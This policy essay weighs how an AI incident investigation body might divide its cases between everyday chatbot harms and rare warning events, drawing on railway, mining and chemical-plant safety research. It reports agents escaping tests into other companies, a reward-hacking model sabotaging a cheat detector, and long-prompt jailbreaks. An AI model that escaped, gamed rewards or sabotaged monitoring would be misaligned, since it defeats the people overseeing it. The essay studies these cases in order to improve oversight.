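Even with a one in ten chance of disaster each time, six safe returns would have been more likely than not. The same caution applies to AI. None of the roughly 30 agent incidents that developers had disclosed by October caused a catastrophe. If all 30 had carried the same risk, that record would rule out only a chance of disaster above about 10% per incident, at the usual 95% confidence level. Most of them probably carried far less risk, and an incomplete visa application could hardly have caused a catastrophe. But the evidence for that has to come from studying the incidents, because the absence of a catastrophe proves very little.

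Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied when a near miss makes people careless and when it makes them act, using hazards such as hurricanes and a storm that threatened an oil rig. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes one of the main findings. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger next time and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened tend to take precautions.

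The wording of a report can therefore affect how readers respond. In 1974 the other airline's notice mentioned "some misunderstanding on the part of flightcrews". A year later the NTSB called the same event a "near-fatal misinterpretation". A pilot who read the second description would have been more likely to check the chart. This is another reason for an investigation body to name the disaster that could have followed.

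### When the developer tells the story

Critics of AI companies point out that a developer can present a near miss as proof that its safeguards work. A company that announces it has blocked nine dangerous requests may be reporting a real success, but its filter could have stopped nine of ten such requests or nine of 90. To tell which, an investigator would need to estimate how many dangerous requests got through, for instance by having people search a sample of the conversations that the filter passed.

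The barrier that prevented harm may also not have been the company's own. A volunteer refused the malicious code and a spam filter caught the false murder tip, but neither was one of the testers' safeguards.

A near miss can also serve as advertising. When Anthropic estimated that its model had done 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign, it was warning the public, but a customer could read the figure as a measure of how much work the model can do. Investors may reason the same way about agents that break into other companies. A developer then has some incentive to overstate how capable and independent its model was, and to say less about the people who directed the model or the safeguards the developer had switched off.

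Advertising alone does not explain these disclosures very well. OpenAI and Anthropic faced lawsuits, formal questions from the EU and demands from the US government over the break-ins of 2026, and a company that wanted only publicity could have found it with less trouble. Developers may well have been honest and still chosen the figures that impressed them most. An investigation body can publish how often the agent tried and failed, what help people gave it, and which safeguards were on, without having to guess at the developers' motives.

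It would help if developers had to say beforehand which safeguards they were relying on. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests that a developer should write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model, setting out its reasons for believing the model poses no national security threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would be a reportable incident, even if nobody had been hurt. Ortega, who works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that the rules in nuclear power, aviation and biological research also cover near misses.

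Suppose a developer had claimed in a document that its monitoring would stop any agent that tried to leave a test, and an agent then left but did no harm. The developer could not easily present this as a success, since the document named the safeguard that had failed. The NRC's analysts similarly have a model of each plant before anything goes wrong, so they do not have to invent the path to disaster afterwards.

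Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed most of the warning events of 2026, which happened in tests. Extending it to tests would be fairly simple, but stopping developers from writing vague claims would be harder. If a company promised only that it had "appropriate" monitoring, almost no event could weaken the claim. Someone outside the company would therefore have to read the document before the model was released and send it back if its claims were too vague to be proved wrong.

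## Whether frequent small harms give warning of rare disasters

A near miss inside an AI developer resembles the disaster it could have become, while most everyday harms, such as those from chatbots and hiring software, do not. Many safety managers would still expect investigating everyday harms to help prevent disasters, because they learned that small and large failures have the same causes. If this were true of AI, an investigation body could work mostly on everyday harms, which are plentiful, and also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

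### Heinrich's triangle

The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich inferred that the minor injuries offered the "most valuable clues" to the causes of accidents, so a factory could learn from them without waiting for a serious accident.

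In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) examined the four editions of the book that Heinrich published and found little evidence for the ratio. In the first three, Heinrich described his source only as a "most interesting and absorbing study". In the fourth, published 28 years after the first, he wrote that it had covered more than 5,000 cases. By his ratio, about 4,500 of those would have been accidents without injury, and Manuele doubts that anyone in the 1920s kept so many files on such accidents. Heinrich's data are lost, and a co-author of the fifth edition told Manuele that he had worked only from the earlier editions.

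Heinrich also changed the claim between editions. In 1931 he wrote that all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second edition he called them similar, and in the third he said they were of the same kind and involved the same person. In an example from Manuele, a construction worker backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. By Heinrich's figures, the worker would have ten chances in eleven of being unhurt.

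Heinrich counted as a "major injury" any case reported to an insurer or to the state, and most of these were not deaths or even fractures. So even a correct ratio would only have related minor injuries, such as bruises, to insurance claims, and we could learn nothing from it about explosions.

Nor would a ratio show that the accidents had a common cause. Suppose that a factory has 300 slips a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, and overfills a chemical tank twice a year, each time with a 1 in 200 chance of a death. The expected number of deaths a year is:

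300 / 100,000 + 2 / 200 = 0.003 + 0.01 = 0.013

If the factory halves its slips, its recorded incidents fall from 302 to 152, but its expected deaths fall by only about 12%, to 0.0115. The manager would report a large improvement even though the tank was as dangerous as before.

American data suggest that minor workplace injuries can fall much faster than serious ones. Manuele cites figures showing that, between 1999 and 2003, insurance claims worth less than $2,000 fell about five times as much as claims worth more than $50,000. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that the rate of recordable injuries (roughly, those that need more than first aid) fell by 65% between 1993 and 2016, yet 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. The number of deaths exaggerates the contrast because the workforce had grown. Deaths per worker fell by only about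 a third over the period.

### Tests on railways, in mines and by type of hazard

Heinrich's data may have been poor, but he could still have been right that minor and serious accidents share causes. Wright tested this in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), using 240 incidents at one British railway company, and published the work with Tjerk van der Schaaf in a journal article in 2004. She read the reports on each incident and recorded which of 21 possible causes, such as fatigue, poor training or badly designed equipment, had contributed. She then compared the mix of causes at three levels of severity.

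| Outcome | Incidents | Causes recorded | Causes per incident | Share of causes that were faulty procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | 17 | 78 | 4.6 | 17% |
| Damage only | 25 | 100 | 4.0 | 12% |
| Near miss | 198 | 572 | 2.9 | 7% |

Only three of the 21 causes differed significantly between the levels. Procedures, training and mistakes due to lack of knowledge each made up a larger share of the causes of the serious accidents. Wright called this qualified support for the idea of shared causes.

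The support is weaker than it sounds because the test could detect only large differences. The fatal and injury accidents yielded just 78 causes, so a cause that made up 10% of the near-miss total would have had to make up about 17% of the serious-accident total to stand out from chance. The company had also investigated serious accidents more thoroughly. A panel heard witnesses after a serious accident, but when a train passed a red signal, a manager usually just interviewed the driver. Drivers who passed three red signals lost the right to drive, and Wright found that drivers tended to say as little as possible. She could not tell whether serious accidents had more causes or whether the panels had looked harder.

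Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, also compared the causes of accidents and near misses, on Dutch railways, and found the same pattern in both. All the incidents involved trains passing signals at danger. It isn't very surprising that a driver misses a red signal for the same reasons whether or not another train is coming.

Evidence from mining is also fairly favourable to Heinrich. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), whose lead author was Patrick Yorio, a US government statistician, used 13 years of records from more than 25,000 sites (mines, according to ISHN's *The safety triangle*). Sites with a larger number of minor incidents were more likely to have a death later, and the link was stronger for the more severe of these incidents. Yorio tested whether small accidents predict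 deaths, but not whether the two have the same causes. A badly run mine may have many of both for different reasons. Still, an inspector could use the prediction to choose which mine to visit without knowing the reasons.

*Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009* (Bellamy, Manuel and Oh, 2014) divided about 23,000 serious accidents into 36 types of hazard. The number of victims fell by about 49 a year, and nine of the hazards accounted for 47 of that decline. The national total would have hidden the differences between hazards. Falls from scaffolds became less common, while falls from ladders showed no clear decline and more people got trapped between machines and other objects.

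Bellamy and colleagues also noted that how serious an accident is depends partly on the type of hazard. Minor accidents were more often falls on level ground and strained muscles, which seldom kill. Bellamy and colleagues assumed, but did not show, that minor and serious accidents of the same type have the same causes. *Seveso Accident Analysis and Safety Management System* (Vallerotonda, Pirone and colleagues, 2016) reports Bellamy's conclusion, from a 2015 paper, that studying workplace accidents can help to prevent major ones, provided that both involve the same type of hazard. On this view, a company can learn about fatal falls by studying a fall that broke someone's wrist, but studying back strains will not help it to prevent an explosion. The railway results fit this view because both the accidents and the near misses occurred in the running of trains.

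### Texas City

The best-known example of a company watching the wrong small accidents is BP, at its refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005 its operators restarted a unit that makes a petrol component. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that they pumped liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower should have held only a few feet of liquid, but it filled to about 158 feet. The level gauge could not measure anything near that height and showed the level as low and falling. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

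Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and relief valves sent it to an old drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a flammable cloud near the ground, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15, all contractors in or near temporary office trailers that BP had allowed close to the unit. Some of the contractors had just returned from a lunch to celebrate a month without a lost-time injury.

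In 2004 the refinery had recorded its lowest injury rate ever, about a third of the average for American refineries. But a sprained ankle and a fatal burn count equally in that rate, and three workers had died at the site that year. The board also found that years of cost-cutting had left equipment in poor repair, and that operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

The refinery had small events that pointed towards the explosion, but hardly any would have appeared in its injury rate. The tower had shown abnormally high levels or pressures in most of its 17 start-ups over the previous five years, and BP had not investigated these as near misses. Flammable material had also escaped from the same kind of drum at least eight times since 1994. BP and the previous owner had passed up chances to connect the drum to a flare, which would have burned off the escaping material.

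At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under former US Secretary of State James Baker to examine its five American refineries. In 2007 the panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. Clay, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Safety & Process Safety*, quote its warning that a company can manage ordinary workplace safety well without doing the same for process safety.

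Texas City shows that a refinery with a good injury record can still be very dangerous, but it doesn't show that minor injuries are useless as evidence. It is one case, remembered because the refinery blew up, and many refineries with low injury rates never had an explosion. Clay and colleagues, most of whom work for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describe a minor accident that taught a great deal. Two workers at a chemical site breathed chlorine and had to take time off, though doctors expected both to recover. Pumps and seals had failed, and the gas had flowed backwards through the water pipes, a route the company's hazard reviews had missed. The company argued that it would not have had to report the leak if nobody had been hurt. The regulator disagreed, but it might never have heard of the leak without the two injuries.

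The same paper describes a man who fell from a roof at a chemical factory and broke a rib. He may have been hurt worse than the chlorine workers, but his fall had no obvious lesson about chemicals. An investigator would have to know how each injury happened to tell which one was a warning of something larger.

### Sorting AI failures by cause

An AI investigation body could repeat BP's mistake by treating a fall in complaints about a chatbot as evidence that the developer's agents were under control. It could also make the opposite mistake and set aside a chatbot death because the headline was about a teenager rather than a rogue agent. To avoid both mistakes, it would have to sort cases by cause. The table lists some causes that might produce both kinds of failure and some that probably would not.

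| Possible cause | Everyday harm it could produce | Warning event it could produce | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards pleasing a user or a scorer | Flattery, dangerous agreement | Cheating and hiding it | Laboratory experiment in 2025; unproven in products |
| Rushed testing | Unsafe replies that testers missed | Agents released or run too early | Mostly allegations |
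| Alarms that nobody acts on | Ignored signs of self-harm | Ignored signs of an escape | Similar failures at one company; common cause unproven |
| Test network open to the internet | Little | Break-ins by agents | Not shared |
| Theft of model weights | Little | Misuse by the thief | Not shared |
| Knowledge useful for weapons | Little | Help towards a weapon | Not shared, though the filters may be |

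The evidence is best for the first row. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI said that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company believed that part of the cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept the tendency in check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also focused on a judge's approval, since they were mainly trying to learn how an automatic marker worked. But users' ratings and an automatic marker are different judges, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the two failures had a common origin.

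An experiment comes closer to showing a link between everyday harms and catastrophic ones. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real company tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also did things nobody had trained it to do, such as sabotaging a tool meant to detect cheating. TIME reported that when a user asked for help because her sister had drunk bleach, one version replied that it was no big deal. One fault in training therefore produced both dangerous advice and sabotage, at least in the laboratory.

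The next step of the experiment shows the risk of relying on everyday harms alone. The researchers gave the model ordinary safety training, using conversations of the kind people have with a chatbot. It then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An investigator who judged it by its chats would have thought it safe, much as someone who judged Texas City by BP's injury rates would have thought the refinery safe. The researchers found that more varied safety training remedied the model's misbehavior.

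There is less evidence that rushed testing causes both kinds of harm. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI shortened GPT-4o's safety tests, but those tests probably did not cover self-harm. OpenAI's account of the 2025 update describes a different problem. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements and trials with users looked good. On catastrophic risks, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days, rather than the months they once had, to look for dangerous capabilities in new models, but it did not connect this to any particular failure. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests three days after agents had crashed the package service in July 2026. It has not explained whether a deadline influenced that decision, and an investigation body could ask.

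Weak monitoring is a more promising candidate for a shared cause. OpenAI's filters allegedly flagged Adam Raine's messages for months without anyone acting, and its staff let a test continue after an alert had led them to the agents' message board. The company may have had one general weakness in responding to alerts, such as giving the people who saw them no authority to stop anything. Or the two failures may have had separate causes, if staff left the chat flags unanswered out of concern for users' privacy but let the test continue because they thought it was harmless. In that case, fixing one would not fix the other. An investigator could tell which explanation was right only by comparing how the company had handled both.

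### Causes that everyday harms would not reveal

No number of chatbot cases would have revealed that OpenAI's test agents could reach the internet through a package service, because customers' conversations do not run on the test network. The company's engineering records did contain small events of the relevant type, including the crash of the service on 4 July. These events were the equivalent of Texas City's abnormal start-ups.

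The theft of model weights is similar. A thief would probably use stolen passwords, software flaws or a dishonest employee, as someone stealing any trade secret might. The small events that could give warning are therefore leaked keys and suspicious logins. The contractors who got a key to Anthropic's models in 2026 took no weights, but a body worried about theft could learn more from how they got the key than from all of that year's chatbot complaints.

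Whether a model knows enough to help someone make a biological weapon depends mainly on its training data and general ability. Consumer complaints would rarely involve this, so testers have to question the model directly. The safeguards against everyday and catastrophic harms have more in common. OpenAI has acknowledged that its self-harm safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that very long prompts could get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse on many subjects, including weapons. An inquiry into a death after months of chat might therefore find a flaw that also affects the weapons filters. Investigators should report such a flaw to whoever tests those filters.

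Investigators can also learn more about rare disasters from some everyday harms than from others. The usual causes of bias in a hiring system have little to do with agents escaping from tests. Discrimination deserves investigation because it harms applicants, and it would be a mistake to justify that work as a way to prevent catastrophes. Investigations of deaths linked to chatbots are more likely to teach something about both everyday harms and rare disasters.

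An investigation body could improve on this evidence by recording the causes of all its cases under one scheme, as Wright recommended for the railways. It could also pick a few minor cases at random each year and investigate them as thoroughly as it would a death. Otherwise, like Wright, it could not tell whether serious failures had more causes or investigators had only examined them more closely.

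Even a good sample of complaints would miss some failures. Clay and colleagues note that injury reports come mostly from places where people work, and so understate the dangers of equipment that runs unattended. Complaints about AI likewise come from people who saw what a system did. An agent that runs overnight on a developer's own servers has no customer to complain about it, so the body would have to look for its failures in the logs.

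## Dividing a limited budget between the two kinds of case

If an AI investigation body assigns investigators to search developers' logs for unnoticed failures, it will have fewer to investigate chatbot deaths and biased hiring tools. How much of each it could do depends first on its size, and one of the two American boards it would most resemble has ten times the budget of the other.

### What two existing boards can afford

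The NTSB has asked Congress for $187 million for fiscal 2027, including $42 million to move its headquarters. According to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the other $145 million would cover running costs and 445 full-time posts, as in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Retirements and a federal hiring freeze had left it with 416 staff in September 2025. They handle more than 1,300 new accidents and incidents in the United States each year and help with about 450 abroad.

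They manage this because most investigations are brief. When a private plane crashes, a single regional investigator often gathers the facts, consults specialists and determines the probable cause. After a major accident, the board sends a team whose specialists in engines, weather or crew performance each lead a group. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the aviation office issued 1,182 reports that only determined a probable cause and six that led to a total of 44 safety recommendations. Across all forms of transport in 2025, the board members adopted 18 reports and delegated the other 1,418 to staff.

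Brief reports can be useful later. In 2025 the NTSB went back to several finished investigations of landing-gear failures on two Cessna models, found a risk of fatigue cracks, and issued two recommendations. Probably none of those accidents would have justified a large team on its own.

Even so, the NTSB can't do everything the law requires. Its annual report for 2025 has a 20-page appendix of investigations it did not complete, including required ones into railway and pipeline accidents.

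The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the Texas City explosion, is much smaller. It had $14.4 million and 42 staff in fiscal 2025, and only two of its five board seats were filled. Its mandate covers any accidental chemical release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial damage, as well as releases that could have killed members of the public. Companies reported 120 incidents that year, according to the board's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and the board sent investigators to six. It finished four reports, each of which took 12 to 16 months.

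The Chemical Safety Board used to open more cases than it could finish. Some investigations dating from 2016 stayed open until it cleared the backlog in December 2023. It now publishes short summaries of serious incidents it lacked the resources to visit, and had covered 81 of them by July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *The Chemical Safety Board Quietly Expands Its Incidents Review* describes a related effort in which staff review reported incidents from the office. They call these reviews "desk investigations".

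Dividing each board's yearly spending by the number of reports it finished gives about $100,000 a report for the NTSB and $3.6 million for the Chemical Safety Board. These figures are crude, because both boards do other work, but they show how much a body can save by keeping most of its reports brief.

The smaller board also has less secure funding. President Trump has tried to close it six times, by the count of the trade magazine Safety+Health, and Congress has refused each time. His fiscal 2027 budget again proposed no funding for it. A House subcommittee approved about $8.2 million, and in June the full Appropriations Committee passed $14 million, which still needed the approval of both chambers and the president's signature (KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026)). The board was still working in September, when it wrote to an Ohio company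 that had ignored its recommendations.

### Choosing cases and grading them

A new AI body would probably be closer in size to the Chemical Safety Board, so it would have to turn down most cases. It could ask five questions about each:

- How severe was the harm, or how severe could it plausibly have been?
- How many people are exposed to the same system or the same fault?
- Is the cause still unknown?
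- Will anyone else find the cause and publish it?
- Could somebody act on a recommendation?

The first question has to include harm that could have happened but did not. In 2023 turbulence seriously injured four people on a Delta flight near Atlanta, and the NTSB's investigation produced no recommendations. The Alaska Airlines blowout caused only minor injuries but led to 19 new recommendations. The Chemical Safety Board has also assigned its few investigators to a warning event, a June 2025 furnace explosion at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania in which nobody was killed or seriously injured. Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion* reports that Shell had already identified this kind of explosion as potentially fatal, but relied on 11 procedures that workers and managers had to follow. Someone opened the wrong valve because a control screen showed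 three valves that looked nearly identical.

A partly known cause may still need investigating. In May 2026 a tank failed at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 workers. Months earlier, an inspection had found that the tank's wall was thinning. Investigators therefore need to explain why the tank stayed in use, just as they would need to explain why OpenAI let its test continue after the alert of 27 June.

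The Chemical Safety Board declines a case if another agency, such as the NTSB, is already investigating it, which is sensible because the NTSB also looks for causes. But the White House argues that the board itself duplicates the work of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, replies in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026) that those agencies mainly look for broken rules, while the board can find causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or poor maintenance. For the same reason, an AI body should not turn down a chatbot death just because a state attorney general has sued.

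Finally, an AI body should consider whether anyone could use its findings. Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* reports that Yenkin-Majestic, the Ohio company mentioned above, never gave a substantive answer to five recommendations the board made after a fatal explosion in 2021. The investigation may still have been worthwhile if other plants with similar equipment learned from it. An AI body should therefore give less weight to whether one developer will cooperate than to whether any developer, regulator or customer could make the recommended changes.

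Here is how the five questions might sort some familiar cases:

| Case | Main reason to investigate | Main reason to hold back | Suggested grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide linked to a widely used chatbot | Millions use the same model, and existing bodies seldom test it | Lawsuits may bring out some of the records | Full for the first case of a type, brief for similar ones |
| Hiring software that hundreds of employers use | Many applicants, and no regulator clearly covers the seller | Slow and needs a lot of data | One study of many decisions |
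| Agent that breaks out of a test into another company | The next target could be a hospital | Few, if the developer controls the evidence | Full |
| Agent that submits incomplete official forms | The same fault could affect payments | Little harm, and the developer can explain the cause quickly | Short entry on file |

Suppose a body has 24 investigators who each work 200 days a year, which gives it 4,800 working days a year. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

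| Grade | Days per case | Cases a year | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full investigation by a team of six | 900 | 4 | 3,600 |
| Brief investigation by one person | 15 | 60 | 900 |
| Short entry on file | 0.5 | 600 | 300 |

The body would deal with 664 cases and spend three-quarters of its time on four of them, so choosing those four would determine how it spends most of its budget.

### Comparing the lives each kind of case might save

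One way to divide the budget is to estimate how much harm each kind of investigation would prevent. House members made this kind of argument for the Chemical Safety Board in a letter from the Office of Rep. Pou (2025), writing that preventing one disaster would save several times the board's yearly budget. Shell put the damage from its furnace explosion at about $95 million, so the board would pay for itself by preventing one such explosion every six or seven years. It is hard to prove that the board prevents that many. The NTSB's chairwoman makes a similar point about her own agency, which succeeds when accidents don't happen.

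For an AI body, all of the following numbers are invented. Suppose that chatbots cause 200 deaths a year, and that investigating everyday harms leads to changes that avert 5% of them. The lives saved each year are:

0.05 × 200 = 10

Suppose also that an AI disaster could kill a million people and has a chance *p* of happening in any year. Spending the same money on warning events would cut that chance by 1% of its value, for example from 0.1% to 0.099%. On average, the lives saved each year are:

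0.01 × *p* × 1,000,000 = 10,000*p*

The two are equal when 10,000*p* = 10, so *p* is 0.001, or 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is a little under 10%. By this calculation, the money should go to warning events if you think the risk is higher, and to everyday harms if you think it is lower.

The answer moves a long way when a single guess changes:

| Change to one guess | Yearly chance of disaster at which the two are equal |
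|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Chatbots cause 2,000 deaths a year | 1% |
| Everyday cases avert 1% of those deaths | 0.02% |
| Warning-event cases cut the chance by only 0.1% of its value | 1% |
| Warning-event cases cost three times as much for the same effect | 0.3% |
| The disaster kills 10,000 people | 10% |
| The disaster kills all 8 billion people alive | About 1 in 8 million |

The last two rows explain much of the disagreement over caseload. If the worst plausible AI disaster is a cyberattack that kills 10,000 people, everyday harms come first unless such attacks are likely about once a decade. If AI could kill everyone, even a tiny chance of that puts warning events first.

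Nobody has measured how much chatbots affect their users' suicide risk. A 1% rise would imply 1,080 deaths a year, and the two kinds of case would then be equally worth investigating if the yearly chance of a disaster were about 0.5%. If the deaths from chatbots, the deaths in a disaster and the effects of the two kinds of investigation could each be three times higher or lower, the break-even chance could be anywhere from about 0.001% to 8% a year.

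The sum also counts only deaths, so it gives no value to an inquiry into hiring software. We could put a price on a lost job or an unfair fraud investigation, but people would disagree about that price at least as much as they do about the chance of a disaster.

### Why all or nothing is usually wrong

Even if warning events came out well ahead, the body should not necessarily investigate only those. The first calculation assumes that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, but investigators learn less each time they investigate the same kind of failure. Even a body that cared mainly about warning events would eventually learn more from investigating a death involving a chatbot than from investigating another escaped agent.

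Suppose instead that the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the effort, so that four times the effort yields twice the value. This is an assumption too, chosen because the arithmetic is simple. The body has 100 units of effort and gives *x* of them to warning events, which are worth twice as much as everyday harms per unit of root effort. The total value is:

2√*x* + √(100 − *x*)

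At the best split, one more unit of effort adds the same value in either place. If it added more in one, the body should move effort there. An extra unit adds 1/√*x* to the value from warning events and 1/(2√(100 − *x*)) to the value from everyday harms. Setting these equal gives:

√*x* = 2√(100 − *x*)

*x* = 4(100 − *x*) = 80

So the body should spend 80% of its budget on warning events and 20% on everyday harms. The next table compares this split with others and shows what happens if the body has misjudged which kind is worth twice as much.

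| Warning events / everyday harms | Value if warning events are worth twice as much | Value if everyday harms are worth twice as much | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 80 / 20 | 22.4 | 17.9 | 20.1 |
| 50 / 50 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 20 / 80 | 17.9 | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| 0 / 100 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |

An even split gets within about 5% of the best value in both cases. A new body that doesn't know which kind of case will teach it more therefore has good reason to start near an even split and adjust later.

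The argument is weaker for people with extreme views. Under the square-root assumption, the best share of the budget for each kind of case is proportional to the square of its value. If one kind is worth three times as much as the other, the best split is 90 to 10, and if it is worth ten times as much, the split is about 99 to 1. Someone who believes AI could soon kill everyone would still spend almost nothing on investigating everyday harms from chatbots.

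The formula also assumes that even a very small effort produces something, but an investigation needs a minimum team. The Chemical Safety Board finished four reports in a year with 42 staff, or about one for every ten people. A fifth of that staff would be about eight people, who might not finish one full investigation a year but could do many brief ones.

### Three reasons to distrust the sums

People who work on everyday harms often reply that nobody knows the chance of an AI disaster, so the calculation only makes a guess look precise. The evidence supports them. An investigation body can't yet estimate that chance from precursors as nuclear regulators do, and a range from 0.001% to 8% could justify almost any caseload. But a body that left the number out and spent everything on chatbots would be acting as though the chance were small or its own work could not reduce it. The calculation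 still helps show which guesses matter most, and so what the body should try to find out.

A related difficulty remains even if the numbers are right. In the first example, at a yearly chance of 0.1%, work on warning events would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a disaster each year, or about 1 in 2,000 over 50 years. Over the same period, the work on everyday harms would save about 500 people. The expected number of lives saved is the same, but some people would reasonably prefer to save the 500. Others would point out that a million people dying at once is worse than a million separate deaths, because it could also destroy hospitals, governments and the means of recovery.

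The argument from fairness is that people whom AI products have already hurt have a claim that possible future victims do not. They didn't agree to bear the risk, and they often can't get the evidence themselves. Medical ethicists describe a similar feeling, the "rule of rescue", that we must help an identifiable person in danger even if the money would save more people elsewhere. But an investigation rarely rescues the person whose case it examines. It cannot help Adam Raine, and the future users it might protect are as unidentifiable as the victims of a future disaster. It can give his family an explanation, though, while a warning-event inquiry usually has no family to give one to. That is a reason to investigate some everyday cases, but it doesn't determine how many.

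Fairness also affects which everyday cases the body takes. If it counted only deaths or waited for complaints, it would miss most discrimination. Even a few studies of automated decisions would reduce this bias.

The last reason is public trust. A body that ignored deaths in the news while studying an agent that had hurt nobody might struggle to explain itself and might lose its funding. The Chemical Safety Board's experience in 2026 offers some evidence of this. The House subcommittee had proposed cutting its budget by more than 40%, and the board was investigating the Longview disaster when the full committee met. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reports that the congresswoman for Longview, who sits on that committee, had promised to fight for the money. The committee then approved $14 million. We can't tell whether the deaths changed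 any votes, but the board would have found its budget harder to defend if it had not investigated.

However, public trust is a poor basis for choosing the whole caseload. News coverage would push the body towards whatever had just happened, and the public would also be angry if a catastrophe followed warnings that the body had not acted on.

### A guaranteed minimum for each kind

The body's mandate could settle part of the division by reserving a minimum share of the budget for each kind of case. For example, it could require the body to spend at least 30% on everyday harms and at least 30% on warning events, and let it use the five questions to divide the remaining 40%. The alternatives are a fixed split, such as half each, or complete freedom to choose.

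Complete freedom to divide the budget gives the best result if the people in charge judge well, but a chair with strong views could drop one kind of case altogether. A fixed split prevents that but doesn't let the body adjust as it learns. Setting a minimum share for each kind loses little if the two are close in value. In the second example, a 70/30 split has a value of 22.2, less than 1% below the best. If warning events were worth ten times as much, the same split would lose about 11% of the best value, while an even split would lose about 23%. The losses from minimum shares are modest given the protection they provide against having chosen the wrong kind.

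A minimum share can also force the body to take weak cases to use up the money. Several rules would limit this:

- The share should be a share of staff time, because a full investigation takes as long as dozens of brief ones.
- Brief investigations and group studies should count towards it.
- At the end of each year, any time left over should go to the common pool.
- If a case belongs to both kinds, such as a chatbot death that exposes a general failure to act on alarms, the body should record how it will count the time before it starts.

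A very large case would need separate money, because it could otherwise take the time reserved for everyday harms. The Chemical Safety Board has an emergency fund for unexpected investigation costs, which held $844,145 in September 2025. Investigating a breach like the one at Hugging Face could quickly use up that much, since the donated model use alone was worth about $400,000.

After about three years, the body could review how it divides its budget between the two kinds of case. By then it would know which investigations had found causes that nobody else had found, which recommendations companies had followed, and whether the same failures had recurred. This evidence would replace some of the guesses about how much an investigation achieves, but it would not show how likely a disaster is.

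For the imaginary body with 24 investigators, a 30% minimum for each kind of case is 1,440 days, enough for one full investigation and 36 brief ones. If Congress cut its budget by the proportion the House subcommittee proposed for the Chemical Safety Board (from $14.4 million to $8.2 million), each minimum would fall to about 820 days, too few for a full investigation. A body that small should probably do mostly brief investigations and save its one or two full teams for the cases of either kind that score highest on the five questions.

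## One body, two branches or separate bodies

Reserving a share of the budget for each kind of case makes sense only if one organisation handles both. Congress could instead create a board for warning events alone, as the two current bills would in effect do, and leave everyday harms to existing regulators. England combined similar work in one health investigator, then separated it in 2023. The United States had a board for rare cyber incidents until January 2025.

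### Three designs

In the simplest design, one body keeps a single list of cases, and the same investigators might handle both a death involving a chatbot and an escaped AI agent. In the second, the body has two branches that share some services, but each has its own head and protected budget. In the third, an independent board investigates only warning events, while consumer, health and equality regulators deal with everyday harms.

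Both kinds of case require people who can rerun a stored model and read its logs, and few people can do this. A body with a single list of cases can move them to the most urgent case, and two branches can share them. Under the third design, every regulator would have to hire its own or do without. The other skills overlap less. Investigating a suicide requires clinicians, a hiring system requires statisticians, and a break-in requires security engineers, so a small body with one list would probably have to borrow some of these specialists.

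Security clearances matter mostly for warning events, because an inquiry into foreign espionage or weapons misuse may depend on secret intelligence. Clinicians who read a dead teenager's chats don't need them. Clearances also make hiring harder. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, said that requiring them for the Cyber Safety Review Board, the American board for cyber incidents, would drastically limit the pool of investigators in a field already short of talent (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024, hearing record).

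Openness is the hardest feature to combine in a single body, because bereaved families want to read everything about their relatives, while engineers who admit mistakes want their interviews to stay confidential.

| | One list of cases | Two branches | Warning-event board beside regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
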